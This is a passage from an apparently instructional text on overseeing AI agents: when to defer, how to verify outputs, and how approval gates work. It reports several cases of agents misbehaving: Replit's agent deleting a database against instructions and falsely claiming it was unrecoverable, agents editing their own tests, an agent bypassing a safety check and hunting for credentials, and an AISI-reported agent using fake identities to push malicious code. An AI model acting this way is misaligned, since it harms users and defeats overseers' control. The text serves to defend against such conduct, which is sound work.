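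Other evidence favours the argument for deference. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 participants answered difficult questions and could always decline. The researchers chose questions that the AI got wrong. With the AI's advice available, people almost stopped declining. They were right about a third as often as people without it, yet their confidence nearly doubled. Rewards for accuracy and penalties for mistakes helped, but participants still declined far less often than they did without AI. Because the advice was always wrong, the experiments can't show whether people would have trusted good advice even more. They suggest that an operator's feeling of certainty is a poor guide to when to defer.

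Expertise probably affects how people work with an AI agent. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) followed 20 professionals who used the same agent on a company's data science hiring test. People who delegated more got further through the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. The experts more often broke the task into parts and examined what the agent produced, but they finished less of the test. The sample is too small to provide estimates for planning, but the pattern should be tested further.

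The break-even condition also assumes that every error is equally bad, which is rarely true. At 95% accuracy the operator in the example spoils 38 outputs and saves 16, so review is still worthwhile if each error it removes would have done more than about 2.4 times the harm of each output it spoils. Reviewing changes of bank details easily meets that condition, because a fraud costs far more than a late payment. The clerk can prevent the loss by refusing the forged account number, without having to find the right one.

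The stakes can also be a reason to defer to the system. An operator who wrongly silences a gas alarm may do far more damage than one who evacuates a building unnecessarily. A sensible deployer might therefore let any operator override the system to be more cautious, but require a second person to approve a less cautious override.

Average accuracy also doesn't show how errors cluster. If 1,000 clerks at different companies each make mistakes in 5% of cases, they will mostly make different mistakes. If all 1,000 companies use one model that is wrong in 3% of cases, it may be wrong about the same invoices everywhere, and a fraudster who finds a layout that the model misreads can send invoices in that layout to every company. When two companies get the same answer from the same model, their agreement is also weaker evidence than two independent opinions would be. Switching to another provider's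 model may not fully solve this, because models from different families can make similar errors. Operators who disagree with the system give the provider a way to discover a fault that affects all its customers, even if those operators are somewhat less accurate than the system. The 1,000-case calculation does not include that benefit.

The argument is about accuracy, but somebody must still answer for the decision. The Hastings Center's *AI Agents Are Transforming Science Research* warns of a "responsibility gap" when heavy reliance on AI leaves no clear human responsible for the harm it causes. Having a person sign off does not close that gap if they had no real chance of catching the error, and only gives the organisation somebody to blame. Operators can take responsibility for accepting an answer if they can explain why they accepted it, so accountability does not require them to override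 more often. If a deployer concludes that its operators can't improve on the system, it can make the output binding by rule, as in tennis, and answer for that rule itself.

### What happens when people and AI systems decide together

If the argument for deference is right, adding a person to an AI system that outperforms them should make the results worse, and researchers can test this. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The researchers expressed the differences in standard deviations (Hedges' *g*) so that they could compare tasks with different scoring.

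Overall, people working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The combination outperformed the people when they were better alone than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI when the AI was better alone (*g* = −0.54).

In more than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, much as an operator does. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. They illustrate this with experiments that used the same interface and an AI that was 73% accurate on each task. People identified fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI, four points below the AI alone. For pictures of birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with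 the AI. That was 17 points above the AI alone, so they must have corrected at least 17 of every 27 errors it made.

The hotel review case is a reason not to rely on the 89% break-even point from the invented example. The AI was wrong in 27% of cases, so people had many errors to correct, yet they still did more harm than good.

These findings support deferring to the system in some tasks where it is clearly better and only accuracy matters, but not as a general policy. The results varied enormously between experiments, and the tasks researchers chose may not resemble ordinary work. When people and software classify the same photograph, for example, the people have no information about it that the software lacks. The researchers also measured performance without considering who would be accountable for a mistake.

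Studies of newer systems have so far shown the same pattern. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier review. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few studies also tested the AI alone. The researchers checked only samples of 30 papers at each stage of the automated work, so some mistakes in the data may remain.

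People and AI together did better in studies where they handled different parts of the task. This is only an association, and the earlier review found just three experiments that had assigned the parts in advance. Still, the finding is consistent with the break-even calculation. If the agent reads the amounts and the clerk rings the suppliers, each adds something the other lacks, and the clerk has fewer chances to change correct amounts to wrong ones.

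### Questions with no single right answer

Much professional work consists of judgment calls, in which competent people could defend more than one answer. According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), people usually assume that an agent may write the code and run the numbers but the expert still makes these calls. The company's researchers tested that assumption in a randomised trial, which Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin describe in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*.

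Fifty analysts with experience in causal inference, the statistics of cause and effect, spent about an hour working with Claude Code. They had to estimate how much an advisory service had helped the farms in a fictional cooperative, and then recommend whether to extend the service or end it. The cooperative's board wanted a productivity gain of about 3% to 4%, but it had not defined productivity. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, reproduces the five decisions the analysts faced:

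| Decision | One defensible option | The other |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per operating cost |
| Method of comparison | Changes over time in enrolled and other farms | Direct comparison with statistical adjustment |
| Farms covered | Enrolled farms only | All members |
| Weighting | Every farm equally | By production |
| Recommendation | Extend the service | End it |

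For each analyst and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to argue for that option honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. The analysts did not know about the assigned leanings.

On the four analytical decisions, the analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, against 50% expected by chance. When the agent leaned towards an option, the probability that they would choose it rose by 72 percentage points. Many analysts probably had no opinion to begin with. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German trade-press account of the trial, reports that in 77% of decisions the agent stated its view before the analyst had taken a position. But even when the agent disagreed with a position that analysts had already taken, they switched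 60% of the time.

The agent's leaning on the final recommendation had a weaker effect, shifting it by 17 points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.069). But the analytical choices could also affect the recommendation, because they could move the estimated gain by several points and the board's threshold was only 3% to 4%. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's leanings on the four analytical decisions were enough to predict 82% of the recommendations to extend or end the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. If an operator checks only the final decision, the earlier ones may already have largely determined it.

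When the analysts later justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Just over half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. Turner concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI doesn't fully capture its influence. The trial cannot show whether the agent persuaded the analysts or they simply went along with it, and either could lead someone to leave the agent out of the explanation.

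Whether the analysts did anything wrong is debatable. Both options were defensible, so following the agent did not make any single analysis incorrect. The usual definition of over-reliance therefore doesn't apply. But the agent's preference came from a coin flip, so it gave no information about which option was better. Its arguments deserved some weight, although they covered only one side. An analyst who asked for the best case for each option could use the arguments and ignore the preference. In 39% of decisions, the analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

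When the researchers ran the agent without assigned leanings, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs, so its preference would not be random in ordinary use. 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, relays the researchers' warning that many teams using one model could produce a false consensus. Ten reports that agree would look like ten independent judgments, although one model's habits might explain most of the agreement. Anthropic's economic researchers raise a similar concern about AI's distinctive analytical choices spreading through the social sciences.

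The agent also seems to have helped. According to the same Chinese report, 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it, and the median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 with it. This comparison is much weaker than the randomised part of the trial because it includes only 11 analysts without AI, who had chosen to work that way, according to an earlier article on 凤凰网. But if the difference is even partly real, telling analysts to avoid the agent would be bad advice. They could trust its code, which they can test, more readily than its view of what the cooperative should value.

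The trial has other limits. It used one task with synthetic data, and nearly a third of the participants had at most two years of experience in analysis. The researchers registered their plan after the first 17 participants had started. The agent was instructed to take a side, which an ordinary agent might do less firmly. These limits don't come close to accounting for a 72-point effect, but the figure could be quite different for a farm economist working on a familiar question.

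### A system's account of its own actions

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with Replit's AI agent. By Lemkin's account, the agent deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, although he had told it to make no further changes. When he asked about restoring the data, the agent wrote that this was impossible. Lemkin tried the platform's rollback function anyway, and it worked. Replit's chief executive apologised and announced that the company would separate test databases from live ones.

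Anyone could check the agent's claim that it had deleted the data, because the deletion left a trace. The agent also claimed that nobody could restore the data, but that depended on Replit's backup system, and an agent that has not tried a restore has no special knowledge of whether one will work. If it would have written the same sentence whether or not the data could be restored, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the sentence deserves no weight. The agent also wrote that it had panicked, which was a plausible sentence for a model trained on human writing to produce, but not a diagnosis of the fault.

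People may be less ready to doubt an agent that confesses to a failure than one that reports success, because a person who confesses usually has something to lose. But a false report of failure can also do damage. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have abandoned the data or rebuilt it by hand.

Asking the system to check itself adds little. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out scientific research, cites the developers of a chemistry agent, who found that GPT-4 could not reliably separate correct results from flawed ones when acting as its own evaluator. The survey contrasts this with mathematical proof, where a separate program can accept or reject each step. It also found that 83% of the 24 working systems it examined had released their code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or traces needed to reproduce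 a run, so for many of them an outsider has little evidence beyond the system's own report.

An AI system's report of its own actions is still useful for deciding where to look. If the system says it deleted the customer table, the operator has good reason to open the database log at once, because checking does little harm if the report is false. If it says a backup completed successfully, the operator needs more evidence before deleting the original.

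### When a match is only a lead

Many police departments tell officers that a facial recognition match is an investigative lead, not grounds for arrest. The software converts a face from an image, such as a shop's camera still, into a set of numbers, compares them with those of photographs in a database, and returns the most similar faces. The similarity score measures how alike two pictures are, not the probability that they show the same person.

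That probability also depends on the size of the database. Suppose the software compares a picture with 10 million photographs and wrongly matches one innocent person in a million. It will return about ten innocent people. If the culprit is also in the database and the software finds them, one of about 11 candidates is the right person; otherwise, none is.

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches after a facial recognition search matched a blurred still from a shop's video to his old driving-licence photograph. The match report stated that it was not a positive identification. To get more evidence, police showed a set of photographs, including Williams's, to a security contractor who had watched the video but not witnessed the theft, and the contractor picked Williams. This added little evidence because the software had selected Williams for his resemblance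 to the man in the video, and the contractor mostly confirmed that resemblance. Under a 2024 settlement, Detroit police may no longer arrest someone solely on a facial recognition match, or on a photo line-up that directly follows one.

Other departments have kept making the same mistake. The Washington Post reported in January 2025 that 15 police departments in 12 states had arrested people after a facial recognition match without independent evidence linking them to the crime. In April 2025, New York police arrested Trevis Williams (no relation) for indecent exposure after software had suggested him and the victim had picked out his photograph. The New York Times reported that he was eight inches taller and about 70 pounds heavier than the man the victim had described, and that his phone's location data placed him miles away.

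In July 2025, officers in Tennessee arrested Angela Lipps for bank fraud in Fargo, North Dakota, after a facial recognition search. The Guardian reported in March 2026 that she spent more than five months in jail before her lawyer obtained bank records showing she had been in Tennessee at the time.

These cases show that the "lead only" rule fails in practice because officers can satisfy its wording with a second piece of evidence that depends on the first. A useful second piece must be able to contradict the match for reasons unrelated to the person's face, as the phone data and the bank records did. The police could have sought both before making an arrest. The cases don't show how often matches are wrong, because nobody publishes a full count of searches and outcomes, and correct matches seldom make the news.

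## Verification: checking critical outputs before they are used

Verifying an output means checking it against evidence from outside the system that produced it, such as the bank records in Angela Lipps's case, a signed contract, a measurement or a phone call. The evidence has to be able to contradict the output.

Verification, by this definition, does not depend on effort. A clerk who spends half an hour studying an agent's report on a supplier may still have verified nothing in it, even though a two-minute call could verify the account number.

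### What falls short of verification

A reviewer who reads for plausibility compares the output with what they expect. This is quick and catches errors such as an invoice for €184,000 worth of printer paper, but it can't catch a forged account number, because one account number looks much like another. It also works less well on a language model's writing than on most people's, because a model trained to produce likely text tends to make plausible mistakes.

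People also check an output by asking the model whether it is sure, or by telling it to fix its errors. The new answer comes from the same training and often the same conversation, so whatever misled the model the first time can mislead it again. An AFP news story, *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), describes a lawyer whose law clerk had found fabricated quotations in a draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reviewing it. Seven quotations in the brief still misrepresented the rulings they cited or did not appear in them. The judge fined the lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course. Asking again in a fresh conversation can help the operator locate errors, because if the two answers differ, at least one is wrong. Matching answers are weaker evidence, since the model may be repeating its mistake.

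An agent's summary of its own work is perhaps the most tempting substitute for checking the work itself, because it reads like an eyewitness report. Operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant relied on a similar substitute in 1979, when a light on the control panel went out as the control system signaled a relief valve to close. The light indicated only the signal, not the valve's position, so the operators believed the valve had closed. It had stuck open, and the reactor lost coolant for more than two hours.

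*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a harmless version of the same mistake. A participant asked a web agent to put a pizza in an online shopping cart, then added garlic puffs and fries to the order. The agent's log listed three items and the participant believed it, but the cart held only two. Similarly, a log entry showing that an agent submitted a payment doesn't establish that the money arrived, so the clerk has to check the bank statement.

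### The five steps

Suppose the wholesaler's agent reads a 40-page warehouse lease and reports that the company can leave without penalty if it gives notice by 31 March. The operator would verify this as follows:

1. **Decide whether the output is critical.** If the date is wrong and the company relies on it, the company may owe another year's rent. That is serious and hard to reverse, so the answer is yes.
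2. **State what would make it wrong.** The deadline could be earlier, the landlord might have to receive the notice by that date, or a later amendment could have replaced the clause.
3. **Go to the original source.** Here this means the signed lease and its amendments, taken from the company's own files. An extract that the agent pasted into its report won't do, because the agent chose what to leave out.
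4. **Check the parts that carry the decision.** The operator reads the notice clause, the penalty clause and every amendment to them, and can skip the agent's account of the parking rules.
5. **Record what was checked.** A useful note gives the clause, the document, the date and the reader's name, and also mentions what the reader did not check, such as the return of the deposit.

The second step is the easiest to leave out. Without it, people tend to check whatever is easy to check, which depends largely on what the agent's report includes. A report that doesn't mention amendments gives the reader no reason to look for any.

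The deployer can settle much of the first step in advance. Under a US Department of Energy (1996) standard, a verification programme should list the components it covers, define when a check is required and prescribe the method. An office can do the same for kinds of output, so that a clerk doesn't have to decide whether a change of bank details is critical.

### Which outputs are worth a check

Checks take time, so a deployer needs a way to ration them. Let *p* be the chance that an output is wrong, *L* the loss if somebody uses it anyway, *d* the share of wrong outputs that the check detects, and *c* the cost of the check. On average a check saves *pdL*, so it pays for itself when

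*pdL* > *c*.

Suppose a company's AI agent gets 1% of supplier payments wrong, and a clerk's check catches 80% of the errors. Checking a $20,000 payment then saves an average of $160 (0.01 × 0.80 × $20,000), while checking a $200 payment saves $1.60. If each check costs $15 of the clerk's time, the break-even payment is $1,875, so the clerk should check the large payment and let most of the small ones through.

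The company should still check a random sample of the small payments, because the calculation holds only while the error rate stays at 1%. If the clerk samples 200 of them a month at a cost of $3,000, a 1% error rate means finding one or two errors, which saves far less than the sampling costs. But if a software update raises the error rate to 10%, the clerk will find about 16. A check on a $200 payment then saves $16 on average and costs $15, so the company should check all the small payments until the provider fixes the fault. Random sampling also makes fraud harder, because a thief who knows that the clerk checks only payments above $1,875 can avoid the checks by forging invoices for $1,800.

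The loss is often quite different from the amount on the screen. An honest supplier who is paid $20,000 twice by mistake will usually return the second payment, so the loss may be an hour of somebody's time. A change of account number shows no amount, but if the change is forged and nobody notices for two months, a company that pays the supplier $20,000 a month loses $40,000.

The detection rate is usually the least reliable number in the calculation, because few deployers have measured it by planting errors. If the clerk detects 20% of errors instead of 80%, the break-even point rises to $7,500. Under a literal reading of the rule, the company should then check fewer payments, but a better response would be to find out why the check is so poor. Some harms are also hard to express in money. A hospital can reasonably require a check of every drug dose an AI system proposes without first assigning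 a dollar value to a patient's life.

### Two checkers

For the most serious outputs, a deployer may want two people to check. If each misses 20% of errors and their misses are unrelated, both miss the same error 0.20 × 0.20 = 4% of the time. If they always miss the same errors, the second person adds nothing, and 20% still get through. In general, two checkers who each miss a share *m*, with a correlation *ρ* between their misses, together miss

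*m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*).

If *m* is 20%, this is 4% plus 16% times *ρ*. A correlation of 0.5 triples the share of errors that both people miss, from 4% to 12%.

Misses become correlated when both people use the same evidence. A second clerk who compares the account number with the same forged invoice repeats the first clerk's mistake. Misses also become correlated when the second person knows what the first concluded. Each person may also take less care because the other is there, which raises *m* itself.

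Nuclear facilities have long had procedures for verification. The Department of Energy's 1996 standard describes independent verification of a component's position as a check separate from the activities that put it there. An earlier guide (Department of Energy, 1993) recommends teaching staff a questioning attitude and ways for the worker and the verifier to avoid undue influence. The *Human Performance Improvement Handbook* (Department of Energy, 2009) treats peer checking as a separate technique. In a peer check, a colleague stands beside the worker and, before the worker acts, confirms that this is the right action on the right component. In an independent verification, another person later determines the component's state alone.

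Over-the-shoulder review and independent checks are both useful in an office. A colleague who looks over the clerk's shoulder before a payment goes out can catch a slip, such as a click on the wrong row. But the colleague has usually heard the clerk's explanation and is likely to share any misunderstanding. To check an account number independently, a second person should receive only the supplier's name and the question "What is their account number?", find the answer without seeing the first one, and then compare the two.

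### Three studies of people checking a web agent

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft Research, ran three studies of how well people check an agent's work. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. The agent, Magentic-UI, carries out tasks in a web browser and shows its plan, each action, screenshots and a final summary.

In the first study, people used the agent themselves. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent could not find the price of a youth ticket and estimated it, and only three participants noticed. One participant saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website, but decided, "I'm just gonna trust it."

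In the second study, participants used one of three kinds of summary to judge whether an agent's answers to finished tasks were right. They caught 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each kind of summary was used with different tasks, which may account for some of these differences. When participants accepted a wrong answer, they most often explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable, and it often was reasonable apart from the one step where the agent went wrong.

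For the third study, the researchers built a new interface around the list of requirements and assumptions and linked each item to the evidence in the trace. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the old interface and four with the new one. Half the answers were wrong.

| | Old interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 73% | 77% |
| Average time when they caught a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
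| Confidence when they missed a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from correct answers, of which people rejected two with the old interface and none with the new one. The new interface therefore slightly reduced under-reliance but did not change over-reliance, and people who missed an error felt more confident than they did with the old interface.

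With so few participants, the time saved could be due to chance, and the rise in confidence only just exceeds what chance might produce. Participants could also use the browser freely, and many redid the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference between the two interfaces. People would be less likely to redo the task in ordinary work.

Still, a good explanation for the result is that the new interface organised the agent's own account better but added no outside evidence. It put a green check mark beside each requirement the agent claimed to have met, and the researchers deliberately kept the mark even where the claim was false. Participants also tended to check what was clearly right or wrong, such as the arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed errors elsewhere.

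The list of assumptions seems worth keeping. In the aquarium task, the agent assumed that the family did not live in Washington State. Residency affects the price, but only two of the 12 participants noticed the assumption. An operator can ask any agent to list what it assumed. The list may be incomplete, but each assumption on it could make the output wrong if it is false.

### Plans and passing tests taken as proof

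Software developers are better able to verify an agent's work than most operators because they can run the code. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them from one technology company, about how they supervise agents. The developers talked most about reviewing finished work, and they had found several ways to shorten it.

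Some took the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done. They had often drafted the plan with the agent, and it was much easier to read than the code. "I don't care what it does in between," one of them said. But the agent writes its plan before it meets any obstacles, and may improvise when it does, as the web agent did when it couldn't find a youth price. Reading the plan can reveal a bad approach, but it can't show whether the agent followed the plan.

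Others took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. This is a much better reason for confidence, since running a program produces a result that the model did not write, but how good a reason depends on where the tests came from. Suppose a company wants a discount on orders over €500, and the agent takes this to include orders of exactly €500. If the agent writes both the code and the tests, the code will be wrong but pass every test. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) points out that coding agents may also modify their own tests. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues thought that people could leave the code unread if they reviewed the tests and took full responsibility for them. That seems workable for some software if the tests are thorough and the agent cannot edit them.

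Developers also tended to trust agents when they knew too little to judge the agents' work. One released a feature in Go, a programming language the developer had not known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and finding that "they looked legit." The review was conscientious, but it only checked whether the code looked plausible, which the developer had little basis for judging.

These shortcuts are sometimes reasonable. A developer who lets an agent "run wild" on a demonstration that nobody will depend on is roughly applying the expected-loss rule. Another interviewee, whose code formed part of a larger system, read and approved every line. Reading every line may soon be impossible for many developers. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* cites a practitioner whose weekly output grew from a few hundred lines of code to between 10,000 and 20,000 after adopting agents. At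 400 lines an hour, reading 20,000 lines would take 50 hours. Reading also misses some errors. *Hedwig* (2026) reports a survey of 21 experienced users of coding agents, in which the most common worry, shared by 13, was subtle bugs that pass review. Neither the interviews nor the survey counted the errors that got through, so they don't measure the harm the shortcuts cause.

### A second AI model as checker

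A second model is cheap to run and can check far more output than a person can. If its check costs five cents and detects only 30% of errors, it still reduces the expected loss on a $200 payment by 60 cents, so the company can run it on every payment.

Such a checker is most useful for errors visible in the documents themselves, like a total that doesn't match its lines, a delivery date before the order date, or a claim with no source.

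The second model may well share the first one's mistakes. Developers train their models on much of the same text, so a common misconception in that text can end up in all of them. Both models may also depend on the same document, and a forged invoice can mislead every model that reads only the invoice. If the second model sees the first one's reasoning, it may follow that too. One of the interviewed developers gave the same prompt to two agents and felt safer when their reports were similar. The agreement is some evidence that the reports are right, but the formula for two checkers also applies here, and the developer had no way of knowing how correlated the agents' errors were.

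A survey of AI systems for research by Ding and colleagues ranks the signals that can verify a result. Programs that check formal proofs rank highest, followed by tests and physical experiments, while human judgment and a model's opinion are both in the bottom band. The survey's examples suggest that a model is more useful when its output can be checked separately. In FunSearch, a system that has produced new mathematical results, a language model proposes programs and a separate evaluator runs them, so a useless program fails even if it looks persuasive. An operator can likewise give a second model the original source and a narrow question, such as "Which clause sets the notice date?", and then read the clause it names. This makes a wrong answer easy to spot, which it wouldn't be if the model only replied that the report looks correct.

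A good AI checker also leaves people fewer errors to find. If it removes 60% of the errors, the error rate among the payments it passes falls from 1% to about 0.4%. A clerk who still caught 80% of the remaining errors would save about $64 on each $20,000 payment, so the check would still be worthwhile. But the clerk would probably catch a smaller share, because the errors are rarer and the easy ones are gone. A model that approves an agent's actions has the same weaknesses, and people have less time to correct its mistakes.

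### Court filings that cite real cases for the wrong point

The courts have produced the largest public record of what happens when professionals don't verify. Damien Charlotin, a lawyer and data scientist, maintains a database of decisions in which a party relied on material that an AI system had made up. According to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal software, the database listed 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States. Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026) counts 14 US decisions involving lawyers in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to that date. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that people without lawyers accounted for about 60% of the US cases up to June 2026. These figures don't give an error rate, because the database includes only errors that a court noticed and nobody knows how many filings used AI without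 trouble. Some of the increase may come from judges and opponents looking harder.

Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists ten fabricated decisions in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the best-known early case, which ended in a $5,000 fine. Anyone who looks up a fabricated decision will find that it doesn't exist, but a real decision that doesn't support the point it is cited for is harder to notice.

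In *United States v. Farris* (2026), Steven Howe, a court-appointed lawyer, was appealing a client's sentence before the Sixth Circuit. The judges became suspicious because his brief's file name was "CoCounsel Skill Results", and CoCounsel is the AI tool of the legal research service Westlaw. They then examined three of the brief's citations.

| Question | What the checker opens | What the judges found |
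|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | The citation, in a legal database | All three did |
| Does it contain the quoted words? | The cited page | None of them did |
| Does it support the argument? | The facts, reasoning and outcome | The brief misrepresented both court decisions it quoted |

The brief said that the court had reversed a longer sentence in one of those decisions, but the court had upheld it. A lawyer who only confirmed that each source existed would have found nothing wrong. Howe had spent six hours on the draft, and no court or bar had disciplined him in 40 years of practice, but he admitted that he had not adequately verified it. The Sixth Circuit removed him from the case, refused to pay him for the appeal and referred him for possible discipline. It held that citing real sources did not absolve him.

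Tools like the one Howe used retrieve real documents before they write, which should make invented cases less common. But UNC Law Library cites a 2025 study that found error rates of 17% to 33% in legal research systems of this kind. A working link to a real decision may even make a lawyer less inclined to read the decision.

The penalties vary widely. The Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 in February 2026, partly because she had not been forthcoming about what happened. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, reports that in *Whiting v. City of Athens* the Sixth Circuit fined two lawyers $15,000 each and ordered them to pay the opponents' legal fees and double costs. The court wrote that lawyers must personally have "read and verified" every citation. In Chicago, a brief with 14 misrepresented points of law cost one lawyer $10,000 and the firm $49,500, according to UIC Law Library's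 *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* (2026). Some penalties compensate the people who did the checking. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York lawyer had to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who uncovered his false citations.

Checking the citations would have cost much less. Suppose only 1% of citations are wrong, reading the cited passage catches 90% of the errors, and a false citation costs $10,000. Each check then prevents an average loss of $90 and often takes only a few minutes.

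### A reviewer who refused an agent's code

An agent that can talk to the person who checks its work can try to persuade them to approve it. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave agents a cybersecurity challenge with open internet access and some safety filters turned off. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how one agent proposed a change containing malicious code to a real open-source project. The agent also created fake identities to press the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, but the maintainer refused.

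A student, Sinan Can Demir, had warned the maintainer. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) recounts that the agent argued with Demir in the project's public discussion and kept urging the maintainer to accept the change. The agent then used a second account to pose as an independent reviewer who had found the code helpful. Demir did not know that the agent controlled both accounts, and he began to doubt his own conclusion.

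Demir settled the question by running the code in an isolated environment and using Claude to help evaluate it. The agent also ran on a Claude model, so Claude's opinion alone would have been a doubtful second check. But Demir could also observe how the code behaved, which did not depend on what any account had written about it. The maintainer also confirmed that the change contained a program for installing malware, and closed the request.

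The agent had meanwhile edited its code to look harmless and claimed that the malicious part was left over from private testing. A reviewer in this situation has to start again, because a check covers only the version that was reviewed.

AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but judged that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided through human vigilance, with no technical barrier that would reliably have stopped a more capable agent. The project did have the advantage that the change could not take effect until the maintainer accepted it. Even if Demir's test had been inconclusive, the maintainer could have refused the change without proving that the code was malicious.

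## Approval gates: actions that must wait for a person

An approval gate is a point where a system cannot continue until an authorised person agrees. An open-source maintainer's control over new code is one example.

Several other arrangements look much like an approval gate on screen. They differ from a gate in what happens if nobody responds, which is also how a proposal differs from an action.

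| Arrangement | What the operator gets | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|
| Approval gate | A request | The action does not happen |
| Notice | A message that the agent is acting or about to act | The action happens |
| Review after the fact | A result to inspect | The action has already happened |
| Instruction in the prompt | A question, if the model follows the instruction | The action may happen anyway |

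Prompt instructions are probably what deployers most often mistake for gates. Suppose the wholesaler writes "always ask before changing bank details" into the agent's standing instructions. The agent asks every time for two months, and everybody comes to see the instruction as a control. But the agent still has permission to make the change, and nothing stops it if it fails to ask. Replit's agent deleted Jason Lemkin's database after he had told it to make no further changes. Zhou and colleagues describe the alternative, in which the rule is a setting that the harness enforces when the agent tries to act. The instruction is still worth writing, because an agent that asks first wastes less time on blocked actions.

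A working gate can also leave the agent a way around it. Suppose the harness blocks the agent's "update supplier" tool until the clerk approves, but the agent can also run commands on the database that holds the supplier records. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post about automated approval, lists similar incidents from the company's own work. In one, a command to release software failed a safety check, and the agent ran it again with an option that skips the check. In another, an agent got a login error and began searching files for other credentials. A deployer should therefore gate the effect, such as a change to an account number, whichever tool the agent uses.

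### What a valid approval needs

A click on "approve" is worth little unless it is clear what the person agreed to and on what grounds. A valid approval meets five conditions:

1. It names the exact action. "Pay €18,400 to this supplier, at this account number, for this invoice" does, and "process today's invoices" does not.
2. It rests on evidence beyond the agent's own account.
3. It comes from someone with authority over that action.
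4. It expires.
5. It lapses if the action changes.

People often say things that sound like approval but don't name the action. In one of Anthropic's incidents, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", which are parallel versions of a program's code. The agent issued a command to delete branches from the shared server, although the user may have meant only the ones on their own machine. Another user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent chose the job with the most similar name, which could have been a colleague's. Automated checks can misread consent in the same way. Anthropic found that in most of the dangerous actions its check let through, the check had correctly identified the danger but counted an earlier, vaguer remark as permission.

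The evidence condition is hard to meet because the agent usually writes the request. For a change of bank details, the screen should show the account number on file next to the proposed one, the date of the last change and the result of the phone call. The ledger software can supply the old number without the agent's help. Anthropic applies a similar principle in its automated check, removing the agent's own messages before the check runs so that the agent "can't talk the classifier into making a bad call". The check did worse when Anthropic left in those messages and the tools' output.

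When one agent hands a task to another, the second receives it in the form of a user's instruction, and everything it does then looks authorised, so Anthropic checks these handoffs separately. An agent can pass on a person's approval but cannot create one. If the wholesaler's matching agent tells its payment agent to pay 14 invoices, the payments still need a person's approval.

An approval should expire when the evidence it was based on is out of date. Suppose the clerk approves a payment on Monday, but the bank's system is down. If the agent retries three weeks later, it may pay a supplier the clerk has already paid by hand.

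The harness can make approvals lapse when the action changes by storing the approved details and comparing them with what the agent submits. A strict comparison will occasionally send a payment back for approval because a bank fee added 40 cents. The deployer can write a small tolerance into the approval to prevent this.

A clerk can validly approve 40 payments with one click if the list is fixed and shows each payee, amount and account number. That approval does not cover a forty-first payment the agent adds afterward. A standing rule such as "Always allow payments under €200 to existing suppliers" exempts a whole class of payments from individual approval. The rule may be sensible, but it is a policy decision, so someone with the authority to set policy should make it.

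### Sorting actions by harm and reversibility

A deployer can decide which actions need a gate by asking how much harm a wrong one would do and whether anyone could undo it. For the invoice agent, the answers might look like this:

| Action | Harm if wrong | Can someone undo it? | Control |
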